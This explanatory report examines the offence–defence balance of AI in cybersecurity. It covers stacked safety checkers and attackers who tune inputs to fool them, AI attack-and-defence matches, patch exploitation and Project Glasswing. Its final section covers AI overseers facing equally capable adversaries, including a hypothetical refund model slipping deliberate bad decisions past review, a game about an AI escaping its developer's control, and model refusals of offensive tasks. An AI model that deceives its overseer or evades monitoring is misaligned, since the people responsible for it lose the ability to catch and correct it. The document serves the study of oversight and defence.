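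When several checkers screen for attacks, their combined protection depends on how often they all miss the same one. If ten checkers each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, all ten miss about one attack in ten billion. If some attacks are harder to spot than others, so that misses correlate at 0.5, all ten miss about 1.3% of attacks, assuming the miss rate varies across attacks according to a Beta distribution. That is much better than a single checker, but far worse than if the misses were independent.

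Real attackers could do better than that, because the measured correlations come from ordinary questions that nobody designed to fool the whole panel. An attacker with a copy of one checker can search for inputs that fool it and then try those inputs on the other checkers.

### The cost in false alarms

If any one checker can block a refund, adding checkers can also turn away more honest customers. Suppose each of the ten checkers wrongly flags 1% of honest conversations. If their false alarms are independent, at least one checker will flag 9.6%, or about 960 of the airline's 10,000 honest conversations a day. If the false alarms correlate at 0.5 in the same way as the misses, the figure falls to about 290, so correlation reduces the harm to honest customers from extra checkers as well as the benefit of adding them.

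A stack of checkers can refuse more harmless prompts than expected from tests of the individual checkers. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the adjustable safeguards in their stack to block only 1% of a collection of general instructions. They tested each safeguard separately and estimated that the whole stack would refuse 60% of the harmless prompts in their test of needless refusals, but it refused 83%.

The airline can instead require more than one checker to agree. The table assumes three independent checkers that each miss 10% of attacks and wrongly flag 1% of honest conversations.

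| Checkers needed to block a refund | Attacks missed | Honest conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| Any two | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| All three | 27.1% | 0.0001% |

These rules would differ less if the checkers' errors were correlated. The airline could also use different rules for different payments, letting any one checker hold a $900 refund for a person to review but requiring two checkers to block a $20 voucher.

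## Matched attack and defence exercises in computer security

A security fix can break the service it was meant to protect. One kind of security competition measures both the benefit and the harm of such fixes. Two teams get identical computers with identical flaws, and each tries to break into the other's computer while protecting its own. When copies of one model played such matches, defenders fixed flaws about twice as often as attackers broke in, but more than half of the computers they fixed also lost some service time.

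### From puzzles to matches

A *capture-the-flag* exercise hides a secret string, the flag, inside a system with deliberate flaws. Submitting the flag proves that the attack worked, so nobody has to judge a written report. Researchers can also give every agent the same challenge. *AgentLSD* (2026), which studies how security agents react to planted deceptions, uses the format for these reasons. It also warns that the flags are artificial and that the challenges are puzzles rather than systems in real use. Unlike a puzzle, which always has a solution, a well-run server may have no way in that anyone can find.

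Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 attack-and-defence matches on Hack The Box, a security training site. Both teams had a computer to protect, whereas in the ordinary form of the exercise nobody defends the system. Each team had one copy of Claude Sonnet 4 attacking and another defending, and each match lasted 15 minutes. A team could earn up to 300 points for capturing flags and up to 200 for keeping its own services available, so a defender that switched everything off would lose points.

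The 23 matches included 46 attacks on 46 computers. Attackers gained access to 13 computers (28.3%), captured the easier flag on six and took full control of one. Defenders patched at least one flaw on 25 computers (54.3%). If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time.

### What counts as a successful defence

A defender can patch a flaw and still fail by taking the website down, patching after the attacker is already inside, or leaving another flaw open. Balassone and colleagues therefore applied two stricter definitions of successful defence, which appear in the third and fourth rows below. The last two rows follow from their match-by-match results.

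| What counts as success | Computers, out of 46 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker gains access | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender patches at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender patches, and services stay fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender patches, services stay fully available and nobody breaks in | 7 | 15.2% |
| Services stay fully available and nobody breaks in, with or without a patch | 18 | 39.1% |
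| Nobody breaks in | 33 | 71.7% |

Defenders often lost availability by changing settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login. This erased most of their apparent lead.

However, the strictest definition counts some good outcomes as failures. On 11 computers, nobody broke in and every service stayed up for the 15 minutes, but the defender hadn't patched anything. If the only test is whether the attacker got in, as it is for an ASR, the defenders succeeded 72% of the time.

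It's less clear that the defenders deserve the credit. Attackers got into 8 of the 25 patched computers (32%) and 5 of the 21 unpatched ones (24%), so patched computers were no safer by this measure. Patching may still help, because some attackers probably got in before the patch, and a computer with an obvious flaw is easier both to attack and to patch. Two copies of one model may well notice the same flaw, and the result then depends on which copy acts first.

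### Why the matches don't establish parity

Balassone and colleagues describe attack and defence as nearly equal under the stricter definitions of successful defence. Their statistical tests found no significant difference, but with so few matches they could easily have missed one. The attackers' access rate was 13 percentage points higher than the strictest defence rate, with a 95% confidence interval of −3.6 to 29.7 points, which includes both parity and a large lead for attackers.

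The effective sample size is even smaller than 46, because the two computers in a match had the same flaws. In 16 of the 23 matches, either both defenders patched something or neither did. The sample is also too small to show much about particular kinds of flaw. For instance, attackers never succeeded on computers with a database-injection flaw, but they made only four attempts.

Both sides had the same model and 15 minutes, but defenders started with administrator credentials for their own computer, while attackers started with only their target's address. This is realistic, since owners have their own passwords, but it means the result reflects the defenders' starting position as well as the model's skill. The time limit probably hurt attackers more, because taking full control of a computer requires several steps in sequence. Attackers also had trouble opening remote command sessions with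 the agent software, and people sometimes had to suggest another method.

Two of the seven researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops that software, and the paper ends by urging defenders to adopt it. An independent replication would therefore be useful, although the counts are easy to check against the published match results. Nobody can replicate the experiment exactly, because Hack The Box closed the arena in June 2025.

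### Larger networks and longer contests

Most tests of AI attackers on whole networks have no defender. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) acknowledges that its own simulated networks lack one, and they also don't penalise an attacker for setting off alarms. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), which came largely from Alias Robotics, compared attacks on the same networks with and without a live defender, using Claude Opus 4.6 as both attacker and defender.

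The table gives the flags that the attacker captured in an hour on two of the networks.

| Defence | 6-computer network | 30-computer network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent, protecting one computer | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| One agent on every computer | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One agent with control of every computer | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

Protecting only one computer did little good because the attacker could go around it, as with Garfinkel and Dafoe's half-length wall. On the smaller network, the defender secured one web server within five minutes, but the attacker used the same flaw on the server next to it. The number of agents mattered much less than how much of the network they could reach. On the larger network, a single agent with control of every computer stopped as many attacks as 30 separate agents, and cost $1.31 instead of $63.

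The zeros on the larger network overstate the defenders' success, because the defenders set firewalls that blocked all traffic. This made every server unreachable, presumably for customers as well as the attacker. The test scored only stolen flags, so this counted as perfect defence. Under the rules of the 15-minute matches, the defender would have lost its availability points.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also ran two longer exercises, one on a company network and one on the networks of a healthcare provider and a government agency. The defender had a 30-minute head start, a map of the network and all the administrator passwords.

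On the company network, with no defender, the attacker took control of 11 computers in about four hours. Against a defender, it took over only six and needed 12 hours, but it still gained control of the accounts for the whole network. The defender had changed those accounts' passwords but left the default password on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in to that system and found the new passwords in the records of the defender's commands.

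The defender won the other exercise. It set up firewall rules before the attack began, detected the attacker after 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later. The attacker spent another six hours looking for a way in and never gained control of a computer. Without a defender, it had eventually taken over both organisations, but it needed about 48 hours over five sessions. Its shortest undefended session lasted about four hours and still gave it control of three computers, so the defender probably made a difference.

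Each exercise was run only once and each side won one, so the results don't show which side has the advantage at equal resources. The mistake with the monitoring system is still informative, because it made the defender lose an exercise in which it had done many other things right. The attacker needed only one forgotten password to win, even though both sides had the same model.

A weaker defender sometimes did just as well. The researchers replaced Opus with alias2-mini, a much smaller model that had captured no flags when attacking the hour-long networks. As a defender on the two networks in the table, it stopped as many attacks as Opus in nearly every arrangement. It also prevented any successful attacks in the exercise with two organisations, though mainly because their passwords were already strong. On the company network, it failed to change the important passwords, locked itself out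 after four hours and lost 11 computers, as many as were lost with no defender. A less capable model may therefore be enough to do routine security work on known systems, but not to work out which weakness matters most.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues expect live defenders to keep these exercises difficult as models improve, because both sides will benefit from the same improvements. They didn't test this. The attacker was Opus 4.6 in every contest with a live defender, so the results don't show which side would gain if both had a better model.

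### What a larger budget buys each side

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested the same models on separate offensive and defensive tasks, with no live opponent in either, and capped the cost of each run. The offensive tasks were 39 capture-the-flag challenges from Cybench, a public benchmark. The defensive tasks were 31 questions about two past intrusions at a fictional company, which the agent had to answer by searching the company's security logs.

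The researchers conclude that extra computation helps offence more reliably than defence. Their clearest example is DeepSeek v4 Flash, a model with downloadable weights. Raising its spending limit from $0.80 to $2.10 per run increased its offensive success rate from 76.1% to 86.4%. On defence, raising the limit from $2.10 to $4.20 increased its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%.

The two budget ranges don't overlap, so offence might have gained just as little above $2.10. The agent also didn't spend the extra defensive money. Its total spending fell from $43.50 to $39.29, even though it made more searches. It was also limited to 250 messages per question, and it reached that limit in 14 of 93 runs with the higher budget. The comparison therefore shows that a larger budget didn't help this agent, but it doesn't rule out that more computation would.

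Kassianik and colleagues also made a fairer comparison over the same range by rescoring finished runs, counting a task as failed if it had cost more than $0.80. The table also shows how much the extra money multiplied the odds of success, treating the defensive score as if it were a success rate.

| Model | Offence, $0.80 → $2.10 | Odds multiplied by | Defence, $0.80 → $2.10 | Odds multiplied by |
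|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% → 74.4% | 2.3 | 91.3% → 93.9% | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% → 86.3% | 2.0 | 73.0% → 73.0% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% → 94.0% | 1.5 | 74.1% → 81.0% | 1.5 |

Opus and DeepSeek gained more on offence. GPT-5.5 gained more percentage points on defence, but it was already near the top of the scale on offence, and its two gains were about the same in odds. Opus was also near the top on defence, with less than nine points left to gain. A fourth model, DeepSeek v4 Pro, gained four points on defence, but its offensive runs were limited to $0.75, so they can't be used to measure gains from spending more than $0.80. These results are some evidence that spending more helps offence more than defence, but much weaker evidence than the headline comparison implies.

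A plausible reason for such a difference is that an attacker can usually tell when an attack has failed and spend more money on another approach, whereas an investigator that has overlooked the crucial log entry may not know that anything is missing. Kassianik and colleagues found that extra defensive spending often paid for further searches after the agent had missed the important clue.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* supports the offensive half of this claim. Seven models attacked two simulated networks, and their progress rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the computation they used. AISI saw no sign of a plateau.

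Another problem with the defensive questions is that their answers have been public for years. Given only the questions, without tools or logs, Opus 4.8 earned 50.0% of the points and GPT-5.5 earned 54.9%. A model that has memorised an answer doesn't need to spend money finding it, which could flatten the curve for defence. Cybench is public too, but the paper reports no similar check for it.

Even a perfect comparison of these tasks would not show how attackers and defenders perform against each other. If a larger budget let attackers solve 10% more puzzles and investigators answer 1% more questions, attackers might still do worse in a real contest, because that 1% could include the answers defenders needed to find them. Measuring the advantage from added resources would require live matches with several budgets on each side, similar to how Howe and colleagues compared attack and training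 compute for classifiers.

### When a model refuses only one side's work

Kassianik and colleagues also found that some models have almost no offensive score to compare with their defensive score. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 offensive runs (three for each challenge) before using any tools. On the defensive questions, it refused only 5 of 93 runs and earned 88.4% of the points. Its offensive score of 0% reflects Anthropic's restrictions rather than the model's ability to attack, so the gap between the two scores is not evidence that defenders have an advantage.

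Refusals can make a model's offensive score misleading. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of 117 offensive runs and solved 9.4% of the challenges. About two weeks later, after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account, it solved 87.2%. Verification probably accounts for most of that increase, though other things may also have changed. Over the same period, its defensive score fell from 91.4% to 78.8%, and easier access to offensive help is unlikely to have caused that drop.

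Refusals give defenders an advantage if criminals need the same commercial model. An airline's security team could use Fable 5 to search its logs, while an intruder would have trouble getting Fable 5 to attack the airline. But DeepSeek v4 Flash refused none of the offensive runs and solved most of them, and anyone can run it without supervision. If the intruder uses DeepSeek v4 Flash instead, the two sides no longer have the same model, and the airline's advantage depends on how much better its own model is.

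Refusals can also hurt defenders, who often need to attack their own systems to find weaknesses. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can trigger and patch flaws in open-source software, counts a refusal as a failure. In the November 2026 results, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.4% in its ordinary entry and 74.6% in an entry marked CVP, presumably the access that Anthropic gives verified security professionals. A security team without that access would have a noticeably weaker tool than the same model could be.

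An experiment meant to compare skill should give the model the same freedom to act in both roles. Dropping refused tasks afterwards isn't enough, because the model may refuse the tasks that look most dangerous, and those could be harder or easier than the rest.

### The same flaws to find, exploit and patch

The log questions and hacking puzzles were unrelated, so one set could simply have been harder than the other. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, avoided this by testing both sides on the same flaws. They collected 40 flaws from 25 real software systems, for which organisations had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. Each flaw gave rise to three tasks:

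- *Detect*: find a flaw without a description of it, and write a program that exploits it.
- *Exploit*: write a program that exploits a flaw, given a full description.
- *Patch*: fix a flaw, given a description, without breaking the software.

One flaw in Lunary, a platform for software developers, let any user delete a project belonging to a different organisation. To exploit it, an agent had to log in as one user and delete another's project. To patch it, an agent had to add a check that the user and the project belonged to the same organisation. A program then tried a known exploit on the patched software and tested whether everything else still worked.

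The table gives success rates within three attempts. The custom agent could only run commands, whereas Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI have special tools for reading and editing code.

| Model and software | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, custom agent | 0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |
| o3, Codex CLI | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, custom agent | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |
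| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Code | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |

With the custom agent, both models were slightly better at exploiting flaws than at patching them, but with the coding tools they were much better at patching. The same model can look like a better attacker or a better defender depending on the software around it. Zhang and colleagues think editing tools help with patches but do little for exploits. This explanation fits the o3 results well, since switching to the coding tools raised its patching rate by 55 points and its exploit rate by only 10.

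The software also affected how often o3 refused. The model refused 14.1% of the time in Codex CLI and 0.37% of the time in the custom agent, whose instructions said that it was helping a security expert earn a reward.

The high patching rates don't show how often defenders would win, because both sides first have to find the flaw, and no agent managed that more than 12.5% of the time. A successful detection in BountyBench already includes a working exploit, so an attacker would have nothing left to do, while a defender would still have to write the patch. If o3 in Codex CLI could patch 90% of the flaws it found, it would find and fix about 11% of all the flaws. A patch also passes if it blocks the one exploit that the researchers wrote, although another might still work. A repair loop, in which another copy of the model attacks the patch, would be a harder test.

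These models date from early 2025, and nobody seems to have published BountyBench results for their successors. CyberBench is the closest current equivalent. In November 2026, the best model on it scored 80.4% across 60 tasks that require triggering a flaw and 56 that require patching one. Because that score combines both skills, it doesn't show whether attack or defence has the advantage. Separate scores wouldn't show this either, since the patching agent starts with an input that crashes the program and a crash report, while the attacking agent gets no description of the flaw.

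EVMbench, a benchmark from OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm, reversed BountyBench's pattern. It tests agents on *smart contracts*, programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reports that GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 72% of the flaws in the exploit test and patched 41.5% of those in the patch test. The gap may partly reflect differences between the two sets of flaws, since TechInformed's *OpenAI and Paradigm launch EVMbench to test AI agents on smart contracts* notes that each test covers only a subset of the full collection.

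Some of the models may also have seen the flaws in training, since about 36 of the 40 projects in EVMbench come from security reviews that ended before August 2025. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) therefore tested agents on 22 real thefts that happened after the models' release. The best agent detected 65% of the flaws, but none of the five agents tested as attackers could profitably exploit any of the 22. This test was harder than the original because the attacker had to gather current blockchain data and obtain the right tokens without hints.

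Detecting a flaw without being able to exploit it is more useful to a defender than to an attacker, because a developer can fix a contract from a correct description of the flaw, while a thief needs a working attack. But the 65% figure doesn't count false alarms, which someone has to work through before fixing anything. The models date from February 2026 or earlier, so attackers with newer ones may do better than zero.

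## Finding and fixing software flaws in the real world

An airline's booking site usually runs on software that other people wrote. When someone finds a flaw in that software, its developer has to confirm and fix it, but the fix doesn't protect the airline's customers until the airline installs it. BountyBench and CyberBench stop once a patch works, but attackers often attack computers whose owners haven't installed the patch yet.

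Both sides can use the same model at almost every stage.

| Stage | How a defender can use the model | How an attacker can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Search the code for flaws | Search the same code |
| Report | Confirm that the flaw is real and judge how serious it is | Write an attack, if the attacker has found the flaw too |
| Patch | Write and test a fix | Keep using the flaw until the fix comes out |
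| Release | Work out which computers need the patch | Study the patch to learn what the flaw was |
| Installation | Test the update and install it | Look for computers that still lack it |

Anthropic says the software industry usually publishes a flaw's details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch comes out if that is sooner. The delay gives users time to update.

### Why a patch also informs attackers

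Anyone who compares a program's code before and after a patch can see where the flaw was. Turning that knowledge into a working attack used to take skill and time, which gave users some protection. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* describes how language models have weakened that protection. One security researcher had GPT-4 analyse the patches for a flaw in a remote-login library and write a demonstration attack. One of the paper's authors exploited several serious flaws within hours, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the public notices about the flaws and the history of the code.

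A patch can also point attackers to flaws it doesn't fix. In 2025, Microsoft patched a flaw in SharePoint, its file-sharing software, and within days Chinese state attackers were exploiting a similar, unpatched flaw.

Many organisations take much longer than a few days to update. A UK government survey found that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) reports that hospital systems take an average of 471 days. IAPS's policy analysis *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites a survey of 150 industrial operators in which only 15% applied patches at least monthly. The main obstacles were staff shortages and fear of stopping operations.

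Such delays caused harm long before AI could write attacks. In 2017, the WannaCry attack hit hundreds of thousands of computers about two months after Microsoft released a patch that would have stopped it. That year, the credit agency Equifax patched a flaw in its web software within days but missed one old application, which attackers used to take records on about 148 million Americans. Some users can't install a fix until a manufacturer provides it. After developers fixed Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in a common encryption library, owners of firewalls and industrial controllers that contained the library had to wait weeks for the manufacturers to rebuild their products. Some manufacturers had gone out of business, so their customers never got a fix.

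Suppose an airline needs 60 days to install a patch, and attackers need 30 days to turn that patch into an attack. The airline is exposed for 30 days. If a new model halves both times, the exposure falls to 15 days. But if most of the airline's delay comes from waiting for a quiet night to restart the booking system, the model may not shorten the 60 days at all, in which case the exposure rises to 45 days. If both times halve but better searching for flaws triples the number of patches, the airline's total exposure across all patches grows by half.

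IAPS reports that the average time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours by April 2026. These figures probably exaggerate the change. If they group flaws by date of disclosure, the average for recent flaws leaves out attacks that haven't happened yet.

### What early access did for defenders

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could search their own software and open-source code for flaws. At the time, Mythos was well ahead of any public model. It scored 57.2 on ExploitBench, compared with 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 21.4 for GLM-5.2, one of the strongest Chinese models.

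Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied the 12 launch partners (including Anthropic) and IBM, which joined in May. Mosk compared them mainly with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms barred from using its models. Mosk measured how each group's disclosures changed between the six months before the launch and the six months after it, and attributed the difference between the two changes to Mythos. This method accounts for lasting differences between the groups, such as the American firms' greater size. It assumes that without Mythos, disclosures would have grown at the same rate in both groups.

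Firms with access disclosed about 2.2 times as many flaws as expected from the comparison, or roughly 36 more per firm each month. They disclosed about 2.5 times as many high-impact flaws as expected, so the extra flaws weren't mostly trivial.

Repairs also didn't slow down. Mosk looked at flaws that researchers had found and the Zero Day Initiative had reported to software makers. Firms with access didn't become slower at fixing them relative to other firms, and the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions still took a median of one day to package fixes for users.

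But these measures cover only flaws the firms had fixed and disclosed. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about the first month, while the study implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 firms. A long queue of unfixed flaws could therefore exist without affecting the measured repair speed.

The project also affected outside researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws but had no access to Mythos. After the launch, those who had worked only on the participating firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms. Some of the benefit may therefore have spread to software that Mythos never searched, although part of the 57% fall may reflect a decline that had already begun.

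### Fewer exploited in proportion, but not in number

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the participating firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. After it, that share fell by about two thirds relative to the share for Chinese firms, but the number of exploited flaws didn't measurably change.

Both can be true because the firms disclosed many more flaws. Suppose they disclose 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14, or 1.4%. If they then disclose 3,000 and attackers still exploit 14, the share falls by two thirds.

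The way people find flaws adds to this effect. Many zero-days are discovered because someone detects an attack, so they count as exploited from the first day. A flaw that a model finds by reading code usually has not been used in a known attack. Adding thousands of these flaws lowers the exploited share even if it prevents no attacks.

The actual figures are less consistent with each other than those in the example because they come from different comparisons. The fall in the share exploited within a month is relative to Chinese firms, and Mosk calls it suggestive rather than established. The number exploited was unchanged relative to 26 large non-Chinese firms, up to May 2026. In the second comparison, the share exploited within three months also fell by about two thirds, while disclosures rose by two thirds or more. A rise of two thirds would lower the share by only 40% if the number exploited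 stayed the same.

Part of the gap may reflect a real fall in the number of exploited flaws. Mosk's central estimate is that about a third fewer flaws were exploited within three months, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 68% fewer to 38% more. The study therefore rules out a doubling of exploited flaws but doesn't show whether Mythos prevented any attacks.

Attackers ignored the extra flaws even though a standard scoring system rated them about as likely to be exploited as earlier ones and, relative to the large non-Chinese firms, public attack code grew roughly in line with disclosures. This pattern fits attackers who have limited time and choose only the most profitable flaws. That is a reason for caution, because a capable model would give them more time.

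### How well the comparison holds up

The size of the increase in disclosures depends on the comparison. The percentages below convert Mosk's estimates.

| Comparison | Increase in disclosures by firms with access |
|---|---|
| 267 Chinese firms, six months after the launch | 119% |
| Only the 27 Chinese technology firms that Mosk identified by name | About 90% |
| 267 Chinese firms, with a separate allowance for Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% |
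| 26 large non-Chinese firms, up to May 2026 | 40% |
| 267 Chinese firms, pretending the launch came a year earlier | −3% |

The last row is reassuring because the method found no large effect where there was no launch. The adjustment for Opus 4.6 matters more. Chinese firms couldn't use that model either, so some of the headline increase may come from access to Anthropic's models in general.

The 40% figure covers only the first two months, so it conflicts less with the 119% than it appears to. The increase relative to Chinese firms was also fairly small in those months, at about 27% and 68%. The two comparisons therefore roughly agree about the early period, but only the Chinese comparison provides evidence of the later surge. Mosk had to stop the other comparison in May because Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access in June without naming them.

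Chinese firms are an imperfect comparison group because they are smaller and must report flaws to their government within two days. If China had begun withholding disclosures after the launch, Mythos would look more effective than it was. Mosk found no sign of this, and Chinese disclosures rose from 157 to 193 a month.

A bigger limitation is that Glasswing gave defenders a head start. Attackers didn't have Mythos, so the study measures what happens when one side gets a much better model, not when both sides have equal ones. In the 100-flaw example, doubling only the defender's share of flaws found, from 10% to 20%, cuts the attacker's zero-days from 9 to 8, while doubling both sides' shares raises them to 16. The head start may also be short. Mosk reports that AISI found leading Chinese models performed about as well on cyber tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier.

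### The queue in open-source software

Repairs have gone less smoothly in open-source software. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of them, or 12%. When Lang quoted the same dashboard in May, it listed 1,596 reported flaws and patches for 97, or 6%. The patched share has doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch has tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Some of those flaws were reported recently, and maintainers may have fixed others without telling Anthropic.

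Small groups of volunteers maintain many of these projects. According to a report quoted on longform.social, several maintainers told Anthropic in May that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. Large software firms can assign paid engineers to handle a sudden increase in reports, which may be why Mosk saw no slowdown among them.

Most of the findings haven't reached a maintainer. *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* (Ticong, 2026) reports 23,019 potential flaws as of May, 6,202 of them estimated to be serious. Five months into the project, the security firm VulnCheck calculated that 9.8% of the findings had reached a maintainer. People have to check each finding before it goes to a maintainer, and some will turn out to be false alarms, so the other 90% aren't all real flaws awaiting a patch.

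Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) calls the low patch rate strange and criticises Anthropic for withholding the details that would explain it. The dashboard publishes a flaw's details only after its disclosure period ends, so outsiders can't check most of the flaws in the total.

### Three forecasts

The optimistic forecast is that defenders eventually win, after a difficult 2026 and 2027. This follows Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern, in which the advantage goes first to offence and then to defence. AI models make it possible to search nearly all existing code and to scan new code before release, so attackers should eventually have few flaws left to find. The first two years are difficult because attackers can learn from each patch about a flaw that slow updaters still have. Models that write attacks make this worse, although they also help maintainers confirm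 which reported flaws are real.

Guo and colleagues expect attackers to gain more in the short term. An attacker can run an unreliable tool a thousand times and use the one result that works, but a hospital that installs a faulty AI-written patch may lose the system it was trying to protect. They also suggest that randomness in AI output could lead the two sides to different flaws, so a defender who searches harder than the attacker could still miss flaws the attacker finds. The repeated scans of Pillow and of chip firmware only partly support this, because runs with the same model produced many of the same findings.

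Guo and colleagues, who wrote before Mythos existed, also think the balance may later shift towards defenders as AI automates repairs and helps developers prove that code is secure. The two forecasts differ mainly on how long attackers will have the advantage before then.

Cheap attack attempts could make that period worse. An attack that costs $500 in skilled labour and brings in $5,000 when it succeeds has to work more than one time in ten to make a profit. If an AI agent can make the attempt for $2, one success in 2,500 covers the cost. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) concludes from this kind of reasoning that defenders need their own attacking agents, confined to closed test networks, to predict which attacks will work. Such agents would help the airline find its weak points, but someone would still have to fix them.

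*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* focuses on "trailing-edge" organisations, which have old software, few security staff and slow procedures. Many have avoided serious attacks because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. AI removes much of that protection. AI could also help these organisations, for instance by keeping a list of every server, which might have revealed the application that Equifax missed. But each organisation has its own mix of systems, so connecting such tools takes money and staff it may not have. An organisation that waits until a wave of attacks begins will compete with everyone else for the same few specialists.

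This third argument seems the hardest to rebut, because it holds even if the model is better at defence than at attack. Giving an airline and its attackers the same model does little to help the airline if only the attackers use it. Mosk's study can't test the argument because it has no data on whether anyone installed the patches.

Later data should help show which forecast is more accurate. If thorough searching works, the number of zero-days in well-searched products should fall, while attacks on flaws that already have patches may keep rising where organisations update slowly. Mosk found no clear fall in zero-days soon after the launch, but attackers had probably developed most of those attacks before it. The participating firms also have only about four zero-days a month, so even a large fall would be hard to detect within six months.

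## AI systems overseeing equally capable AI systems

The airline's staff can't read 10,000 conversations a day, so the airline might have another copy of its refund model review the decisions. That copy would be an *overseer*, an AI system that checks, judges or monitors another's work. In experiments that set overseers against equally capable opponents, the overseer won easily at some tasks and hardly ever at others. Improving both sides helped the overseer more often than its opponent, with some clear exceptions.

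Oversight is most like attack and defence when the refund model has started breaking the rules, perhaps because its training rewarded it for pleasing customers. The model used to defend against fraudsters, but it now acts as an attacker against the overseer, and each refund it handles gives it another chance to get a bad decision past review.

But the overseer usually has a stronger position than a model defending against an outsider. The airline can show it the flight record, every tool the refund model used and perhaps the refund model's private reasoning. The overseer can hold a payment, ask the refund model the same question in two separate sessions, or call in a person. The airline may also permanently bar a refund model from issuing refunds after catching it once, whereas a fraudster who fails can open a new account.

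The overseen system may also have no intention of deceiving anyone. Suppose 202 of the day's refunds are wrong, 200 by mistake and two deliberately. An overseer that catches every mistake but neither deliberate refund still catches 99% of the wrong refunds. A good record on ordinary errors is therefore weak evidence of how an overseer would handle an equally capable opponent. Researchers usually test that by instructing a model to act as the opponent, which measures how well the model can deceive an overseer but not how often it would choose to.

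### Two ratings for each model

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had up to 14 models play four oversight games against one another. Each model played both roles and got two Elo ratings, one as an overseer and one as an adversary, the player trying to defeat oversight. The ratings predict the result of any pairing:

overseer's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((adversary's rating − overseer's rating) / 400)).

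The researchers then plotted both ratings against each model's general ability. They measured general ability with a third Elo rating, from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. This rating is an imperfect measure because voters may reward a pleasant style as well as ability.

In their model, each role's rating is flat at low general ability, then rises in a straight line, then flattens again. On the lower plateau, an AI is too weak to play the game properly, so small improvements make no difference. On the upper plateau, it already plays as well as the game allows, like an adult at noughts and crosses. The researchers checked this with a game in which players take turns adding between one and four to a total, and the first to reach 21 wins. The weakest AIs were about equally bad, stronger ones did progressively better, and the best ones found the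 winning strategy and stopped improving.

### When both sides have the same ability

Let *g* be the general ability that both models share, measured from some starting level. On the rising part of the lines, the two ratings are

overseer's rating = *a* + *m* × *g*

adversary's rating = *b* + *n* × *g*.

Subtracting one from the other gives

overseer's lead = (*a* − *b*) + (*m* − *n*) × *g*.

The gap in intercepts, *a* − *b*, is the overseer's lead at the starting level. The gap in slopes, *m* − *n*, is how much that lead changes with each point of ability that both sides gain. The sign of the whole expression shows which side has the advantage at equal resources, and the sign of *m* − *n* shows which side benefits more from added resources. If the slopes are equal, the lead never changes. The capability-gap curve for jailbreaks assumes equal slopes, so it predicts the same success rate for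 equally capable models at every level.

Suppose the overseer starts 120 rating points ahead and gains 0.5 rating points for each point of general ability, while the adversary gains 0.8. If both have general ability *g*, the overseer's lead is 120 − 0.3 × *g*.

| Ability both sides have gained | Overseer's lead | Overseer's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 67% |
| 400 | 0 | 50% |
| 800 | −120 | 33% |

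Both models are better at their jobs in the bottom row than in the top row, but the overseer's win rate falls from two-thirds to one-third.

The plateaus can change this outcome. If the adversary's rating stops rising at 600 because it already uses every trick the task allows, and the overseer's keeps rising, the overseer leads by 40 points at 800 and wins 56% of the time instead of 33%. If the overseer's rating stops at 600 and the adversary's doesn't, the overseer trails by 220 points at 800 and wins 22% of the time. Extending a straight line to much stronger models is therefore risky, even when the line fits today's models well.

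### The four games

| Game | Overseer's job | Who gained more from general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the player who is secretly eliminating the others | Overseer |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is defending the right answer | Overseer |
| Wargame | Stop a fictional AI from escaping its developer's control | Overseer |
| Code audit | Notice that a model has tampered with a program | Adversary |

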